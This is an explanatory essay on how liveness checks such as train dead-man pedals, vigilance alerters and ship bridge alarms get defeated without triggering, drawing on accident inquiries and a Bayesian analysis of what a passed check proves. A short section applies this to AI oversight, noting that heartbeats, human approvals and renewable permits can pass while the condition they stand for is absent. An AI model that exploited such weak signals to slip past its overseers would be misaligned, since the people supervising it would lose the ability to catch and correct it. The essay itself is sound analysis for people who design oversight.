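# How Dead-Man Switches and Heartbeat Checks Are Defeated Without Triggering, and What This Means for AI Oversight

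## What does a liveness check show, and what does it leave unproved?

A liveness check is a safeguard that acts when an expected sign of life or attention fails to arrive in time. Railways, ships, factories and computer systems all use some form of it. The check usually stops the system, for example by applying a train's brakes or halting a program. On a ship, it sounds an alarm to wake someone else.

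A lawn mower shows the principle. To run a new walk-behind rotary mower in the United States, the operator has to keep hold of a control bar on the handle. The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires a brake that stops the blade within three seconds of the operator letting go. Someone who trips or faints releases the bar without deciding to, and nobody else has to see the fall. But the bar responds only to being held, so the blade also keeps turning for an operator who is reading a phone instead of watching the ground ahead.

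### What counts as a sign of life

The mower's bar is a dead-man control, which is a pedal, handle or bar that a person must hold in position for the machine to keep running. Continuous pressure serves as the proof of life. According to Wikipedia's *Dead-man's vigilance device*, the main weakness of these controls on railways is that they can stay in position permanently, deliberately or by accident.

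A vigilance device addresses that weakness with a timer that stops the vehicle unless the operator responds at intervals, so the proof of life is now a recent action. Some versions keep the pedal and require the driver to release it briefly and press it again. American railroads call the device an alerter, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) describes how it works. The timer restarts whenever the engineer (the American word for a train driver) moves certain controls. If none of them moves for long enough, an alarm sounds in the cab. If the engineer still does nothing, the brakes apply and the power drops to idle.

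Under the current rule, which FindLaw reproduces, those controls include the throttle, the brakes, the horn and the bell. The interval in seconds is 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds, so it is about 40 seconds at 60 mph. Whatever the track speed, a train covers about two-thirds of a mile between the last accepted action and the alarm. Moving the throttle is a task-linked signal, one that the engineer produces by doing the job itself. A long run may need few such movements, so the alerter also has a reset button, which has no effect on the train. American regulators have come to prefer the alerter to the dead-man control. For lines without cab signals or automatic train control, the passenger-train rule in CustomsMobile's *Automated monitoring* accepts either device on older locomotives but requires an alerter on those ordered since September 2000.

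Ships carry an equivalent, the bridge watch alarm. The International Maritime Organization's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) set out its sequence. The system stays quiet for 3 to 12 minutes, then a light flashes on the bridge. If the officer on watch does not respond, an alarm sounds there 15 seconds later, and after another 15 seconds it sounds where the captain or a backup officer is. Ninety seconds after that, it sounds for other crew members. A single action by the officer cancels the light and any alarms and starts a new quiet period.

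In computing, a heartbeat is a message that a program or device sends at intervals, and its arrival serves as proof that the sender is still running. A watchdog timer is a counter that restarts or stops a computer unless the software resets it in time. Here the reset serves as the proof, but failed software can sometimes keep resetting the timer.

An interlock differs slightly from the rest because it depends on a state and has no timer. It prevents a machine from running while a guard is open or some other condition is unmet. ISO (2024), the international standards body, defines it in much the same way in the final draft of its standard on interlocks. The proxy for safety is the position of a switch, which a part on the guard operates as the guard closes.

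### Signal, condition and harm

With any of these devices, it helps to distinguish the signal, the condition it stands for, and the harm the designers want to prevent. On a ship's bridge, the signal is a press of the reset button, the condition is that the officer is awake, well and keeping a lookout, and the harm is a collision or a grounding. The International Maritime Organization intended its alarm to monitor the officer's awareness, but "a single operator action" resets it, because that is what the designers could measure.

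A second gap lies between the condition and the harm, since an attentive person can still make a terrible decision. In March 2025 the container ship Solong hit an anchored tanker, the Stena Immaculate, at 16 knots, killing a seaman named Mark Angelo Pernia. The captain had the watch alarm off. In *R v Vladimir Motin*, the judge, Baker (2026), considered whether the captain had kept no proper lookout, or had kept one and then navigated incompetently without warning anybody. In the second case, a watch alarm would have had nothing to detect. Baker preferred the first explanation, but made no finding that a working alarm would have prevented the collision because he thought any such claim speculative.

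A signal also becomes outdated. At Solong's speed, a ship travels 3.2 nautical miles during the longest quiet period the standard allows, and a button press at the start of that period is no evidence of what the officer does at the end of it.

An alternative to the pedal or button is to monitor the engineer's alertness directly. *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* (Dunn, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this with nine passenger-train engineers in a full-size simulator, on a long, dark, uneventful run meant to tire them. A fixed camera followed each engineer's head and eyes, and five of the nine also wore eye-tracking glasses. The camera located heads well but tracked pupils poorly for more than half of every participant's session. The glasses lost one engineer's pupils for five minutes. The engineers also shifted in their seats and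 stood up more as they tired, so the camera lost their faces when monitoring mattered most. The team concluded that neither system, in its current form, could give a dependable minute-to-minute reading. The trial was small, and running both systems at once may have caused some of the trouble, but for now the pedal and button have no ready replacement in a locomotive cab.

### Why silence is easier to catch than a false pass

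Liveness checks work best against failures that cut off the signal, as many do. If a driver collapses, a cable breaks or a program crashes, the signal ends and the machine stops, so the designer does not need to foresee which failure will occur. The drawback is that the check occasionally halts the system when nothing is wrong. People notice these false stops immediately and complain about them.

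A false pass occurs when something satisfies the check although the condition it stands for is absent. The device's simplicity, which helps when the pulse stops, is a weakness here because any pulse restarts the timer, whatever produced it. No alarm sounds and the machine runs normally, so nobody has a reason to look. Operators learn fairly quickly how often a check stops them for nothing, but they may never learn how often it has let an unfit person through unless a crash brings in investigators.

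Five routes lead to a false pass, or to a dead check that can no longer stop anything:

1. Something holds the control in place. Many Canadian locomotive engineers used to weight the pedal, often with a worn-out brake shoe, according to UrbanToronto's *Hinton train collision*, while at Waterfall in Australia in 2003 the pedal stayed down under a driver who had lost consciousness.
2. The response becomes habit, and the hand finds the button with little thought behind it. ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry automated systems can't replace humans* reports the finding of US accident investigators that an alerter can reset on inputs that do not necessarily show continuing engagement.
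3. Something else sends the signal. After a fatal head-on collision at Hoxie, Arkansas, in 2014, the Federal Railroad Administration found that an automatic horn on one series of 40 locomotives reset the alerter with every blast, though it could not determine whether an alarm would have prevented the crash.
4. The person attends only when checked, and drifts off again between prompts. The ground for this is well prepared in cars that steer and hold their speed under the driver's supervision, where a UK evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, found lower attention and monitoring.
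5. Someone switches the check off. Solong's captain gave his reason in court, as Pletschke (2026), in *Waking up to the BNWAS*, quotes it: "I trusted myself".

Some of these defeats are deliberate and others accidental, often within the same route. The brake shoe was a deliberate choice, unlike the unconscious driver's foot. The horn circuit came from the factory that way, and there is no sign that anybody meant to weaken the alerter. For interlocks, ISO defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that bypasses the device or puts it out of action. A wider definition suits liveness checks better, because passengers are no safer when the defeat is accidental. In this wider sense, defeating a safeguard means making it ineffective, deliberately or by accident, while the machine keeps running.

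Switching off the alarm is the least subtle of the five, and it is not rare at sea. In *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023), Britain's marine accident investigators, MAIB, counted 81 completed investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts since 2009. In 20 of them, an officer had kept watch alone at night or in poor visibility, somebody had disabled the alarm, or both. Because the count combines the two practices, the alarm was disabled in at most 20 cases. Contributing factors included crews regarding the alarm as a nuisance and keeping its key or code on the bridge. Crews also used standalone units that needed a separate press, when an integrated one could have detected movement or ordinary use of the bridge equipment. The International Maritime Organization had asked for tamper-proof equipment that only the captain could switch off, but on Solong the captain was, in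 Baker's words, "routinely operating without" the alarm.

### How much a pass is worth

Passing a check is evidence that the operator is fit, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the strength of that evidence. In an invented example with round figures, an operator is unfit (asleep, ill or not attending) 1% of the time, and a fit operator passes 99.9% of checks. Of 100,000 checks, 99,000 reach a fit operator, who passes 98,901 and misses 99. The other 1,000 reach an unfit operator, and the value of the check depends on how many of those the operator passes.

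If the unfit operator passes 90% of the time, 900 of the 99,801 passes are false. A pass therefore lowers the chance that the operator is unfit from 1% to about 0.9%. If the unfit operator passes only 1% of the time, 10 of the 98,911 passes are false, and a pass lowers the chance to about 0.01%.

| Share of checks an unfit operator passes | Chance of unfitness after a pass | Chance of unfitness after a miss |
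|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 83% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 91% |

The right-hand column shows why liveness checks are well regarded. Even when an unfit operator passes nine times in ten, a miss raises the chance of unfitness from 1% to about 50%, which is ample reason to stop a train. A pass on the same check barely changes the 1% estimate. So a device can have a good record of justified stops and still offer almost no reassurance when it doesn't trigger.

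A pass multiplies the odds that the operator is unfit by the unfit operator's pass rate divided by the fit operator's. If unfit operators pass 90% of checks and fit operators pass 99.9%, this ratio is about 0.9, and only a much lower pass rate among the unfit would reduce it appreciably. Designers can lower that rate by making the check more demanding, but fit operators will then miss more often too. Even if they miss only one check in 1,000, a check every 53 seconds, the alerter's interval at 45 mph, would cause a false stop about every 15 hours of running.

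Repeated checks add evidence only if an unfit operator who passes one check could still fail a later one. Suppose the chance of unfitness starts at 1%, the unfitness lasts through ten checks, and an unfit operator has an independent 90% chance of passing each one. Ten passes in a row would then lower the chance of unfitness to about 0.35%. Now suppose instead that in nine cases out of ten an unfit driver's foot rests on the pedal and keeps it down, and in the tenth it slips off at once. An unfit driver who passes the first check will then pass all ten, so the chance of unfitness is about 0.9% after the first pass and still about 0.9% after the tenth. If a weight holds the pedal down, fit and unfit drivers pass equally often, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the chance of unfitness stays at 1% after any number of passes.

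This is why the International Maritime Organization requires that holding a reset device down must not prolong the quiet period, and why a driver has to release the vigilance pedal and press it again. Both measures treat a stuck control as a missing signal. Neither helps against a source of fresh pulses, such as the Hoxie horn, or against a person who has learned to press the reset out of habit.

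### The same signals in AI oversight

AI oversight relies on signals of this kind in three places. First, the system sends messages, such as heartbeats and status reports. These show that whatever sends them is running, but the people in charge want to know whether the system is working correctly and within its instructions. Second, a human overseer approves proposed actions, and the approval is meant to show that the overseer has understood and judged them. Third, permits let a system run until a set time unless somebody renews them, and a renewal is meant to show that somebody has decided it is still safe to continue.

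The same arithmetic applies to an overseer's approvals. If 1% of proposed actions are unsound, and the overseer approves 99.9% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones, about 0.9% of the approved actions are unsound.

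## How did a dead man's pedal stay down at Waterfall?

On 31 January 2003 a four-car passenger train left Waterfall, a station in New South Wales about 40 km south of Sydney, with 47 passengers, a driver in the front cab and a guard in the rear one. About a minute and a half later it overturned on a curve and slid into a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died. The train had a dead-man pedal meant to stop it if the driver collapsed, but the brakes never came on.

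The official account, the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, came from a team that included police officers, the state's rail regulator, outside consultants and staff of the State Rail Authority, which ran the train. The train carried two data loggers, but State Rail had not finished commissioning them and nobody had switched them on. The investigators therefore reconstructed the journey from signalling logs, which record when a train enters each stretch of track, and from acceleration tests on a similar train.

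The train left the station normally, at medium power. A driver would usually have kept to medium power until the end of a 40 km/h zone, about 440 metres past the platform, but full power came on shortly after the train cleared the platform and stayed on. The next limit was 75 km/h. A driver would normally have shut off the power on reaching that speed, then braked for the curve, where the limit was 60 km/h. This train entered the curve at about 117 km/h, above its overturning speed there of about 110 km/h.

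The driver was 53, and the post-mortem found a blockage of up to 90% in one of his main coronary arteries. The pathologist agreed that if he had collapsed in the street, his heart would have been the likely cause of death. The investigators concluded that he had very probably become incapacitated soon after leaving the station. They also considered brief involuntary sleep, which was a real possibility because he had just returned from five weeks' leave to shifts that began at 1:12 in the morning, but they found the medical evidence more convincing. The cause matters when judging the pedal because it was meant to catch a driver who collapsed, and the design documents made no provision for one whose attention lapsed.

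### Easier to hold than to set

The train was a Tangara, a type that entered service in 1988. Its driver could use either of two dead-man controls, a twist grip on the power handle or a pedal, and was probably using the pedal. He had to hold it in a middle position, because too little or too much pressure would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes.

After the accident, investigators measured the forces on this pedal and on those of five other Tangaras. Setting a pedal took between 83.8 and 95.6 newtons, roughly the weight of 8.5 to 9.7 kg. The driver could then ease off, and the pedal released only when the force fell to between 39.4 and 54.4 newtons, or about 4 to 5.5 kg.

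Engineers call this kind of gap hysteresis, meaning that a device switches off at a lower force than the force needed to switch it on. It is useful in a cab because a driver's foot shifts on a moving train, and with a single threshold every small lapse in pressure would brake the train. But it also makes the pedal a much weaker check once somebody has set it. For example, a limp leg might rest on the pedal with a force of 60 newtons (a figure invented for illustration). It could have held down any of the six pedals after a conscious driver had set them, even though it was too light to set one itself.

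Nobody had specified a minimum release force for the pedal, so one that stayed down under a very light load broke none of State Rail's rules. One drawing did specify a minimum force of 73 newtons to set the pedal, but it applied only to some of the cars, and the investigators found no pedal forces in the drawing for the others.

Raising the release force above the load of a resting leg would have made the pedal release, but drivers would have had to press harder for hours at a time. Some already complained of injuries resembling repetitive strain from the dead-man controls. A pedal that released under a heavy man's resting leg might also exhaust a light driver. Lawyers for the manufacturer argued that nobody can design a dead-man pedal without limitations, and that State Rail's specification had not required one.

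### The incapacitation tests

The investigators put three police volunteers of the dead driver's height and weight in a Tangara simulator to find out whether an unconscious driver could hold the pedal down. A foot heater sat above the pedal, as in the crashed train. The volunteers pretended to be asleep or unconscious while two synchronised cameras filmed them, especially their feet. The team then repeated some of the scenarios in the non-driving cab of a moving train, with police volunteers and qualified drivers, and found that the simulator had represented a real train properly.

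A person weighing more than 110 kg could keep the pedal set with the weight of their legs alone if both feet were on it and pushed forward to the wall of the foot well. Someone of the driver's weight could also do it with one foot while sitting with legs crossed, although a person 184 cm tall had to move the seat back to do this comfortably. Jamming the knees under the console or the feet under the heater also held the pedal down.

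Only the twist grip gave an uncertain result. A limp hand could sometimes keep it in the set position, but the team could not repeat this reliably.

These tests were small, and the volunteers went limp on request rather than losing consciousness. They show that a man of this build could hold the pedal down, but not that the driver did. The three simulator volunteers all matched the driver, so their runs could not show how light a person could be and still hold the pedal down. The 110 kg figure does not mean that the pedal was safe with lighter drivers. The driver weighed about 118 kg, and the investigators judged that the weight of his legs had probably kept the pedal down.

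### Flagsticks under the desk

Drivers could also defeat the same pedal deliberately. Some drivers who spoke with the investigators knew of colleagues who wedged the stick of a red signal flag between the desk and the pedal. The investigators found marks that could have been made by a flagstick under the desk in the train's rear car, and similar marks in all 29 other Tangara cars they picked at random. In eight cars, somebody had also put a gum-like substance in the upper part of the foot well, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. The investigators also heard of people using elastic bands and bags to hold the twist grip in place.

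The team also heard anecdotes suggesting that maintenance workers used a flag or something similar to hold the pedal during unofficial procedures, which would leave the same marks. The investigators thought drivers were more likely to have left them, because of the gum and the extent of the marks.

Even if they were right, the marks are better evidence of how many cars had their pedals blocked than of how many drivers blocked them. Drivers move from one train to another, so a fairly small number of them could have marked the whole fleet over several years. Nothing suggested that the driver who died had ever blocked his pedal, and the most likely explanation in his case is still that his own weight held it down.

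### Why nobody caught it in testing

The pedal from the crashed train worked correctly when investigators tested it. It had presumably passed many earlier tests too, since drivers checked its basic operation every day before taking a train out, and maintenance staff checked it every 90 days. The only recorded method for the 90-day check was for an engineer to press the pedal with a foot until the indicator light came on.

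That confirms only that a conscious person can set the pedal. To find the weakness, someone would have had to set the pedal, let their legs go limp and see whether the brakes came on. Measuring the release force would also have helped, but the maintenance manuals contained no standard to compare it with.

State Rail had no preventive maintenance programme for the pedal because it considered the number of failures insignificant. But a pedal that would stay down under an unconscious driver still works normally for a conscious one, and drivers seldom collapse, so few failures would have come to light.

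### Fourteen years of warnings

One of State Rail's own instructors had reported the problem to the Tangara project manager in November 1988. The instructor wrote that with feet at the front of the plate, "the weight of my legs will hold ...". Jamming the feet under the heater had the same effect.

The manufacturer, Goninan, replied in December 1990 that it could not reproduce the problem. In March 1991 it conceded that the problem was theoretically possible, but only with a driver weighing more than 115 kg. Ten years later, a doctor examining the Waterfall driver for State Rail recorded his weight as 116 kg and passed him as fit for duty.

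Outside experts also warned about the pedal. At the public inquiry, a consultant named Anderson described the warnings he had given, as the World Socialist Web Site reported (WSWS, 2003). In 1992 he had examined a similar train, the Explorer, and concluded that the weight of an incapacitated driver's leg might hold its pedal down. He repeated the concern about Tangaras in 1994 and 1999, and recommended adding a vigilance device. A rail steering committee dismissed the idea, insisting that the train's motion would dislodge an unconscious driver's foot. According to WSWS (2004), at least three expert reports gave this warning between 1992 and 1996. The site is partisan, but its account fits the official one, in which the investigators describe a considerable number of letters and papers about the pedal over the 12 years before the accident.

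The committee's objection could be tested. When the investigators tried the pedal on a moving train, the motion did not fix the problem, and they photographed a seated driver's leg holding the pedal down without effort as the train moved.

According to the NSW Ministry of Transport, State Rail also based its medical standards on the assumption that the dead-man system would always stop a train if the driver collapsed. The periodic examinations assessed a driver's current condition, not the risk of a future heart attack. Because State Rail trusted the pedal, it had less reason to identify the drivers most likely to need it.

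State Rail's safety procedures called for a hazard register, where someone might have recorded the instructor's memo alongside the consultants' reports, but the investigators found none. Five days after the accident, a driver reported that a foot wedged under the heater could override the pedal, and the internal documents the investigators saw treated this as a new discovery.

### Why the guard did not stop the train

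State Rail also relied on the guard, who sat in the rear cab with an emergency brake valve within reach. The crew had tested the valve before leaving Sydney. The guard told the public inquiry that he had not used it, and a forensic examination confirmed this.

The guard had about 70 seconds after full power went on. In that time he would have had to notice the speed, recognise it as dangerous, probably call the driver by intercom or bell and wait for an answer, and then brake early enough to slow the train before the curve. He had no system to warn him that the train was going too fast, and he had not been trained to recognise this himself.

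Speeding was also common on that stretch. Of the 209 trains that passed through between 24 and 31 January, 77 averaged more than the speed limits allowed, and the investigators thought that guards might have become used to travelling at up to 90 km/h there. Those trains had braked before the curve, and the guard had another reason to expect this driver to brake too, because he knew him as a cautious man.

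Some guards were reluctant to challenge drivers, and drivers generally expected a guard to call them before touching the brake. Fatigue may also have slowed the guard, who was on the fifth of nine early shifts. His lawyers suggested he had briefly fallen asleep, but he denied it.

The guard said he realised that the train was out of control only when it did not brake at the usual place. He was in effect using the driver's routine braking as a liveness check. The braking was due just before the curve, so by the time he could notice its absence, it was too late to act.

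### Would a vigilance device have been in time?

The Tangaras had no vigilance device, although several other types of train in the state did. The public inquiry commissioned a study of what would have happened if the Waterfall train had carried the device then used on double-deck intercity trains. That device had a timer that was reset by signals linked to the driver's tasks, and the length of the timer depended on the train's speed.

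The driver's last action was probably to apply full power, about 68 seconds before the train passed a signal close to the curve. Devices of this type could go from quiet period to flashing light to alarm to braking in less than 60 seconds. The brakes would have had at least eight seconds to act before the signal, and the train needed to lose only about 7 km/h to fall below its overturning speed. The study concluded that the device would have prevented the accident.

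The investigators reported that conclusion, but in their analysis they wrote only that such a device "could have prevented" the accident. The more careful wording seems right, given how few seconds there were to spare. The calculation also assumes the driver could do nothing, but a drowsy driver might have answered the alarm.

They also declined to treat a vigilance device as a completely reliable substitute for a dead-man control, or even as a completely reliable backup, because of its delay. On another stretch of track, a train might reach its overturning speed before the device's shortest sequence ends, whereas a working dead-man control applies the brakes as soon as the driver lets go.

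One answer is to fit both a dead-man control and a vigilance device. Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005) permits several arrangements for trains on its lines in New South Wales. One combines a dead-man control, a task-linked vigilance device and a train stop, which is trackside equipment that brakes a train if it passes a red signal. Another omits the vigilance device. That arrangement would probably not have saved the train at Waterfall, because the signals ahead of it were clear.

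### The same pedal problem at Hinton

Canada had held a similar inquiry 17 years earlier. On 8 February 1986 a freight train passed a stop signal near Hinton, Alberta, ran onto a single-track section and hit a passenger train, killing 23 people. The judge who led the inquiry, Foisy (1986), found in *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* that neither train had braked. The freight train's engineer was tired and in poor health, and Foisy could not rule out a heart attack or stroke.

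The freight train's lead locomotive had a dead-man pedal. If the pedal rose, a whistle sounded, and six seconds later the brakes came on. In *Signal System*, another part of the report, Foisy confirms that engineers often weighted the pedal, sometimes for entire trips. They did this partly to avoid discomfort, but stopped whenever a supervisor rode with them. In 1985, government inspectors checked the pedals on 5,341 locomotives and found 750 (14%) not working.

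At Hinton, Foisy had ample testimony that engineers blocked their pedals but none about this engineer's habits, so he could conclude only that somebody might have disabled the pedal on one or both trains. The Waterfall investigators, by contrast, had a plausible explanation of how the pedal stayed down without anyone tampering with it.

The freight train's second locomotive had a better device, a vigilance system called a "reset safety control" that the engineer could reset by using any of six controls or pressing a button. The railway, CN, had put another locomotive in front because an understanding with the engineers' union required the more comfortable cab to lead. Foisy thought there was "a strong possibility" that the device would have averted the collision if it had been in the lead locomotive. The conductor at the rear, like the guard at Waterfall, could also have stopped the train.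 CN's rules required him to brake if he could not reach the front crew by radio, but he did not brake.

Foisy recommended installing vigilance devices quickly, but he also wanted equipment that would brake a train automatically when its crew failed to obey a signal or a speed limit. He wanted it on Canada's centrally controlled main lines by the end of 1989. Such equipment is an independent limit, a safeguard that caps the harm whether or not the liveness check works. It would have acted whatever had happened to the engineer, and the crew could not have bypassed it from the cab. The Tangara that left Waterfall in 2003 had no such equipment to limit its speed.

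## Can a driver pass a vigilance check while dozing?

A vigilance device might have saved the train at Waterfall if its driver had collapsed, but a drowsy driver can still move a hand or foot to respond to one. From the 1970s to 1990, German researchers studied how awake a person has to be to respond in time.

They worked with SIFA, the vigilance device on German locomotives. The driver holds down a control, which starts a timer. If the driver hasn't released the control after 30 seconds, a lamp lights. A horn sounds at 32.5 seconds, and the brakes apply at 35. Releasing the control briefly before the brakes apply restarts the cycle. If a limp leg kept the control down, as at Waterfall, the brakes would apply within 35 seconds.

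### A rhythm instead of a response

The lamp is meant to prompt the driver, but a practised driver may never see it. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device* (1977), Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues suspected that after years of practice a driver could work the device correctly while the rest of his driving got worse. They observed drivers on an electric locomotive, compared trained and untrained people in a laboratory while recording brain waves and eye movements, and made recordings during monotonous car driving. The work was still in progress when they published, but they had already found that drivers develop a spontaneous rhythm that lets them keep operating the device correctly even when their vigilance is low.

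The group later interviewed about 50 drivers, who released the control at their own pace, every 10 to 20 seconds, or between 1,440 and 2,880 times in eight hours of running. At that pace, they release it at least ten seconds before the lamp would light, so a driver can respond quite late without being warned that his responses are slowing.

Next, the researchers put people in a dark, silent chamber with the device and recorded their brain waves. Some participants drifted into light sleep and still released the control in time. The researchers proposed that the brain repeatedly becomes more active for a moment, the person moves, and the drowsiness returns. With practice, they suggested, these brief arousals synchronise with the SIFA cycle.

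This first account relied on sample recordings, which could show that such a thing happens but not how often. The participants also had nothing to do except operate the device. A real driver has a track to watch, which might keep him more awake, but he might also stop watching it while his foot kept operating the device on time.

In further experiments, published in 1990, twelve experienced train drivers operated SIFA under extreme monotony. None made major errors, even though long slow waves in their recordings indicated a massive loss of vigilance. The researchers then compared them with twelve truck drivers who had never used the device. Nine train drivers and four truck drivers fell into light sleep at least once, but the train drivers set off the horn less often per episode. The truck drivers made three errors that would have stopped a real train.

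With only twelve people in each group, the gap between nine and four could be partly chance, and train drivers may differ from truck drivers in more than their experience of SIFA. But the pattern of horn warnings does suggest a learned skill. The truck drivers received fewer warnings than the train drivers when alertness had slipped only a little, but more once the slow waves of deeper drowsiness appeared. Practice therefore seems to have helped mainly during deeper drowsiness, which the device is meant to detect.

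Years of daily use appear to have made unfit drivers more likely to pass the vigilance check, so a pass may be better evidence of fitness for a new driver than for a veteran.

SIFA did rouse the drivers, whose heart rates rose when they operated the control after light sleep. But the rise was larger than the task needed and peaked only after the driver had finished the movement, and the researchers regarded it as an extra strain. The experiment included no driving task, so it could not show whether a driver roused this way would also notice a red signal, though a defender of SIFA could still argue that waking him every few seconds must be better than letting him sleep.

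### American attempts at an alerter that needs thought

Accidents raised the same suspicion in the United States. After a collision on Conrail, a freight railroad, an expert named Tepas watched a demonstration of the alerter and the pedal used to acknowledge it. He concluded that the engineer could have pressed and released the pedal in his sleep. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported this in 1989 and called for a pedal or new device that would require more thought than a reflex.

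On 9 August 1990 two Norfolk Southern freight trains collided near Sugar Valley, Georgia, after the engineer of one failed to stop at a signal. He had been working nights, six days a week, for about a month. According to the NTSB, he came off duty at about 5:10 on the Sunday morning before the accident, took the next two days off and went back to a daytime routine.

His locomotive had an alerter, and he last moved the throttle at least 2,376 feet (724 metres) before the collision. The NTSB wrote that even if he responded to the alerter after that, he may not have been alert. Tepas had explained that a sleeping person can tell sounds and lights apart and respond by reflex to a familiar one. On these locomotives a light flickered for about ten seconds before the alarm sounded, and in a dark cab a sleeper could perceive it through closed eyelids. The light spares an alert engineer the noise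 of the alarm, but it also gives a dozing engineer time to respond before any sound loud enough to wake him.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999) describes an attempt to fix this that took most of a decade and failed. After Sugar Valley, the NTSB urged the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to determine the optimum alerter design. The FRA began research on a modification that would stop engineers from resetting existing alerters while dozing, and approved money for a prototype. The contractor then withdrew because it saw no market for the product, as railroads were expected to adopt positive train separation, equipment that keeps trains apart automatically.

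In 1997 the regulator declined to spend more on the idea. It preferred to address fatigue itself and to pursue train separation, which limits a train independently of its engineer. The NTSB agreed that both were worthwhile, but objected that train separation would not be widespread for the foreseeable future, and closed its recommendation as "Unacceptable Action". The regulator had a good engineering case, since a train that brakes itself needs no proof that the engineer is awake. But until such trains arrived, engineers would go on using alerters that they could reset in their sleep.

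An accident that July had shown that a half-awake engineer can carry out a routine action and still miss an emergency. Near Delia, Kansas, a Union Pacific freight train ran for 9 minutes 24 seconds along a siding, passed the stop signal at the end and hit the side of another train, killing its own engineer, who had probably fallen asleep. The other crew had flashed their headlight and radioed him repeatedly, but he did not answer. Shortly before the collision he dimmed his own headlight, as engineers do when they meet an oncoming train, but he did not brake. The NTSB thought that the other train's horn had possibly woken him, and that he was too startled, disoriented or drowsy to realise what he needed to do.

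His locomotive had no alerter, and the NTSB thought that even an ordinary one might have helped to keep him awake. In a new recommendation, it went further and called for every locomotive on lines without train separation to have a "cognitive alerter system that cannot be reset by reflex action".

Dattel, Popkin and Pollard (2002) compared a conventional locomotive alerter with one that set a simple mental task in *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers*. Four university students each did monotonous tasks in one day session and one night session, lasting four or eight hours, with a different alerter in each. Students using the mental-task alerter had their eyes closed for less of the time at night and reacted faster in the tasks by day.

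The results are encouraging but very weak. There were only four students, and each used one alerter by day and the other by night, so any comparison at the same time of day was between different people. The trial measured whether the mental task kept people more alert, but it did not establish whether someone who dozed off anyway could still answer correctly, which was the NTSB's concern.

The ordinary alerter meanwhile stayed in service. Aboukhalil's 2006 MIT thesis, *Systems Approach to the Design of Locomotive Fatigue Management Technologies*, describes engineers who must respond to it about once a minute at normal speed if they make no other control movements. Pressing the switch becomes so automatic that they still do it when drowsy or in light sleep. Aboukhalil also mentions anecdotal reports of engineers making the same movement at home in bed.

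### The tram at Sandilands

Early on 9 November 2016, in darkness and heavy rain, a tram overturned on a curve at Sandilands in Croydon, south London, killing seven of its 69 passengers. According to *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017), the report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), the tram entered the curve at 73 km/h, where the limit was 20 km/h. Any speed above 49 km/h would have overturned it.

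The tram's power and braking lever had a built-in dead-man control. The driver had to press the lever down with a force of at least 5.5 to 8.5 newtons, about the weight of 0.6 to 0.9 kg. If he let go, an alarm would sound, and four seconds later the emergency brake would apply. The designers intended this to stop the tram if the driver collapsed and fell from his seat. The control could not detect a loss of awareness if the driver kept pressing, and RAIB noted that the weight of an arm is sometimes enough to hold the lever down. The control worked correctly in tests after the accident, and there was no evidence that anyone had disabled it.

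The driver had taken this curve at least 693 times in less than two years. On the approach he accelerated to about 80 km/h, then had very little to do for about 49 seconds while the tram ran through a series of tunnels. No other part of the tramway gave drivers so little to do for so long. RAIB concluded that he had most likely lost awareness of the driving task, possibly in a microsleep, a short involuntary sleep. He had got up at about 3:30 that morning and may have been short of sleep.

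The tram's data recorder shows that about 185 metres before the curve, the driver moved the lever from power to braking and back to power in about one second. Full ordinary braking from that point would have brought the tram below its overturning speed in about 144 metres, given normal grip on the rails. Instead, he did not brake again until 57 metres before the curve. The tram had no vigilance device, but if it had carried one that the lever could reset, this movement would have started a new quiet period just before the curve.

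Afterwards, London Trams, which maintains the fleet, began measuring the force needed to hold the levers down. Scheduled examinations then found six levers that needed less than the minimum force.

The operators also installed Guardian, a camera system that detects closed eyes, like the monitors now common in cars. It sounds an alarm and vibrates the driver's seat but does not apply the brakes. Stewart (2020), in *RAIB Report*, a letter from Britain's rail regulator to the accident investigators, explains that Guardian had no rating for use in safety-critical equipment, so nobody could have certified a link to the brakes. Stewart adds that Guardian could mistake a driver looking carefully to one side for an inattentive one, and that the operators thought braking every time in city streets would do more harm than good.

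Guardian recorded 382 fatigue events in the 11 months from April 2018. The operator used the data to redesign drivers' duties, and Guardian then recorded 167 events in the ten months from April 2019, about half the monthly rate. The operator supplied these counts to the regulator, and they exclude any drowsiness that the camera missed. Even the lower rate is more than one fatigue event every two days on a network with about 150 drivers.

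Croydon uses a separate system to guard against speeding, the danger that killed people at Sandilands. At 13 high-risk places, a beacon in the track triggers full ordinary braking if a tram exceeds the speed limit by more than 5 km/h or 10%, whichever is greater, regardless of whether the driver is asleep or careless.

### Almost a minute of ordinary driving

On 17 May 2019 a tram in Manchester ran through the Deansgate-Castlefield stop, passed a stop signal at about 9 mph (14 km/h) and entered the path of another tram. The second driver happened to glance to his right and stopped just in time. RAIB's *Signal passed at stop and near miss, Deansgate-Castlefield tram stop, Manchester* (2020) concluded that the first driver had lost awareness for almost a minute.

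He kept operating the controls during that minute. As the tram approached the platform, he moved the lever from braking to coasting. Four seconds later he applied a little power, and eleven seconds after that he braked slightly. He then sounded the whistle twice for people on a pedestrian crossing and braked harder. Once the front of the tram was over the crossing, he applied power again. He later remembered neither the people nor the whistle. RAIB explained that a person can react automatically to something conspicuous without fully processing their surroundings consciously.

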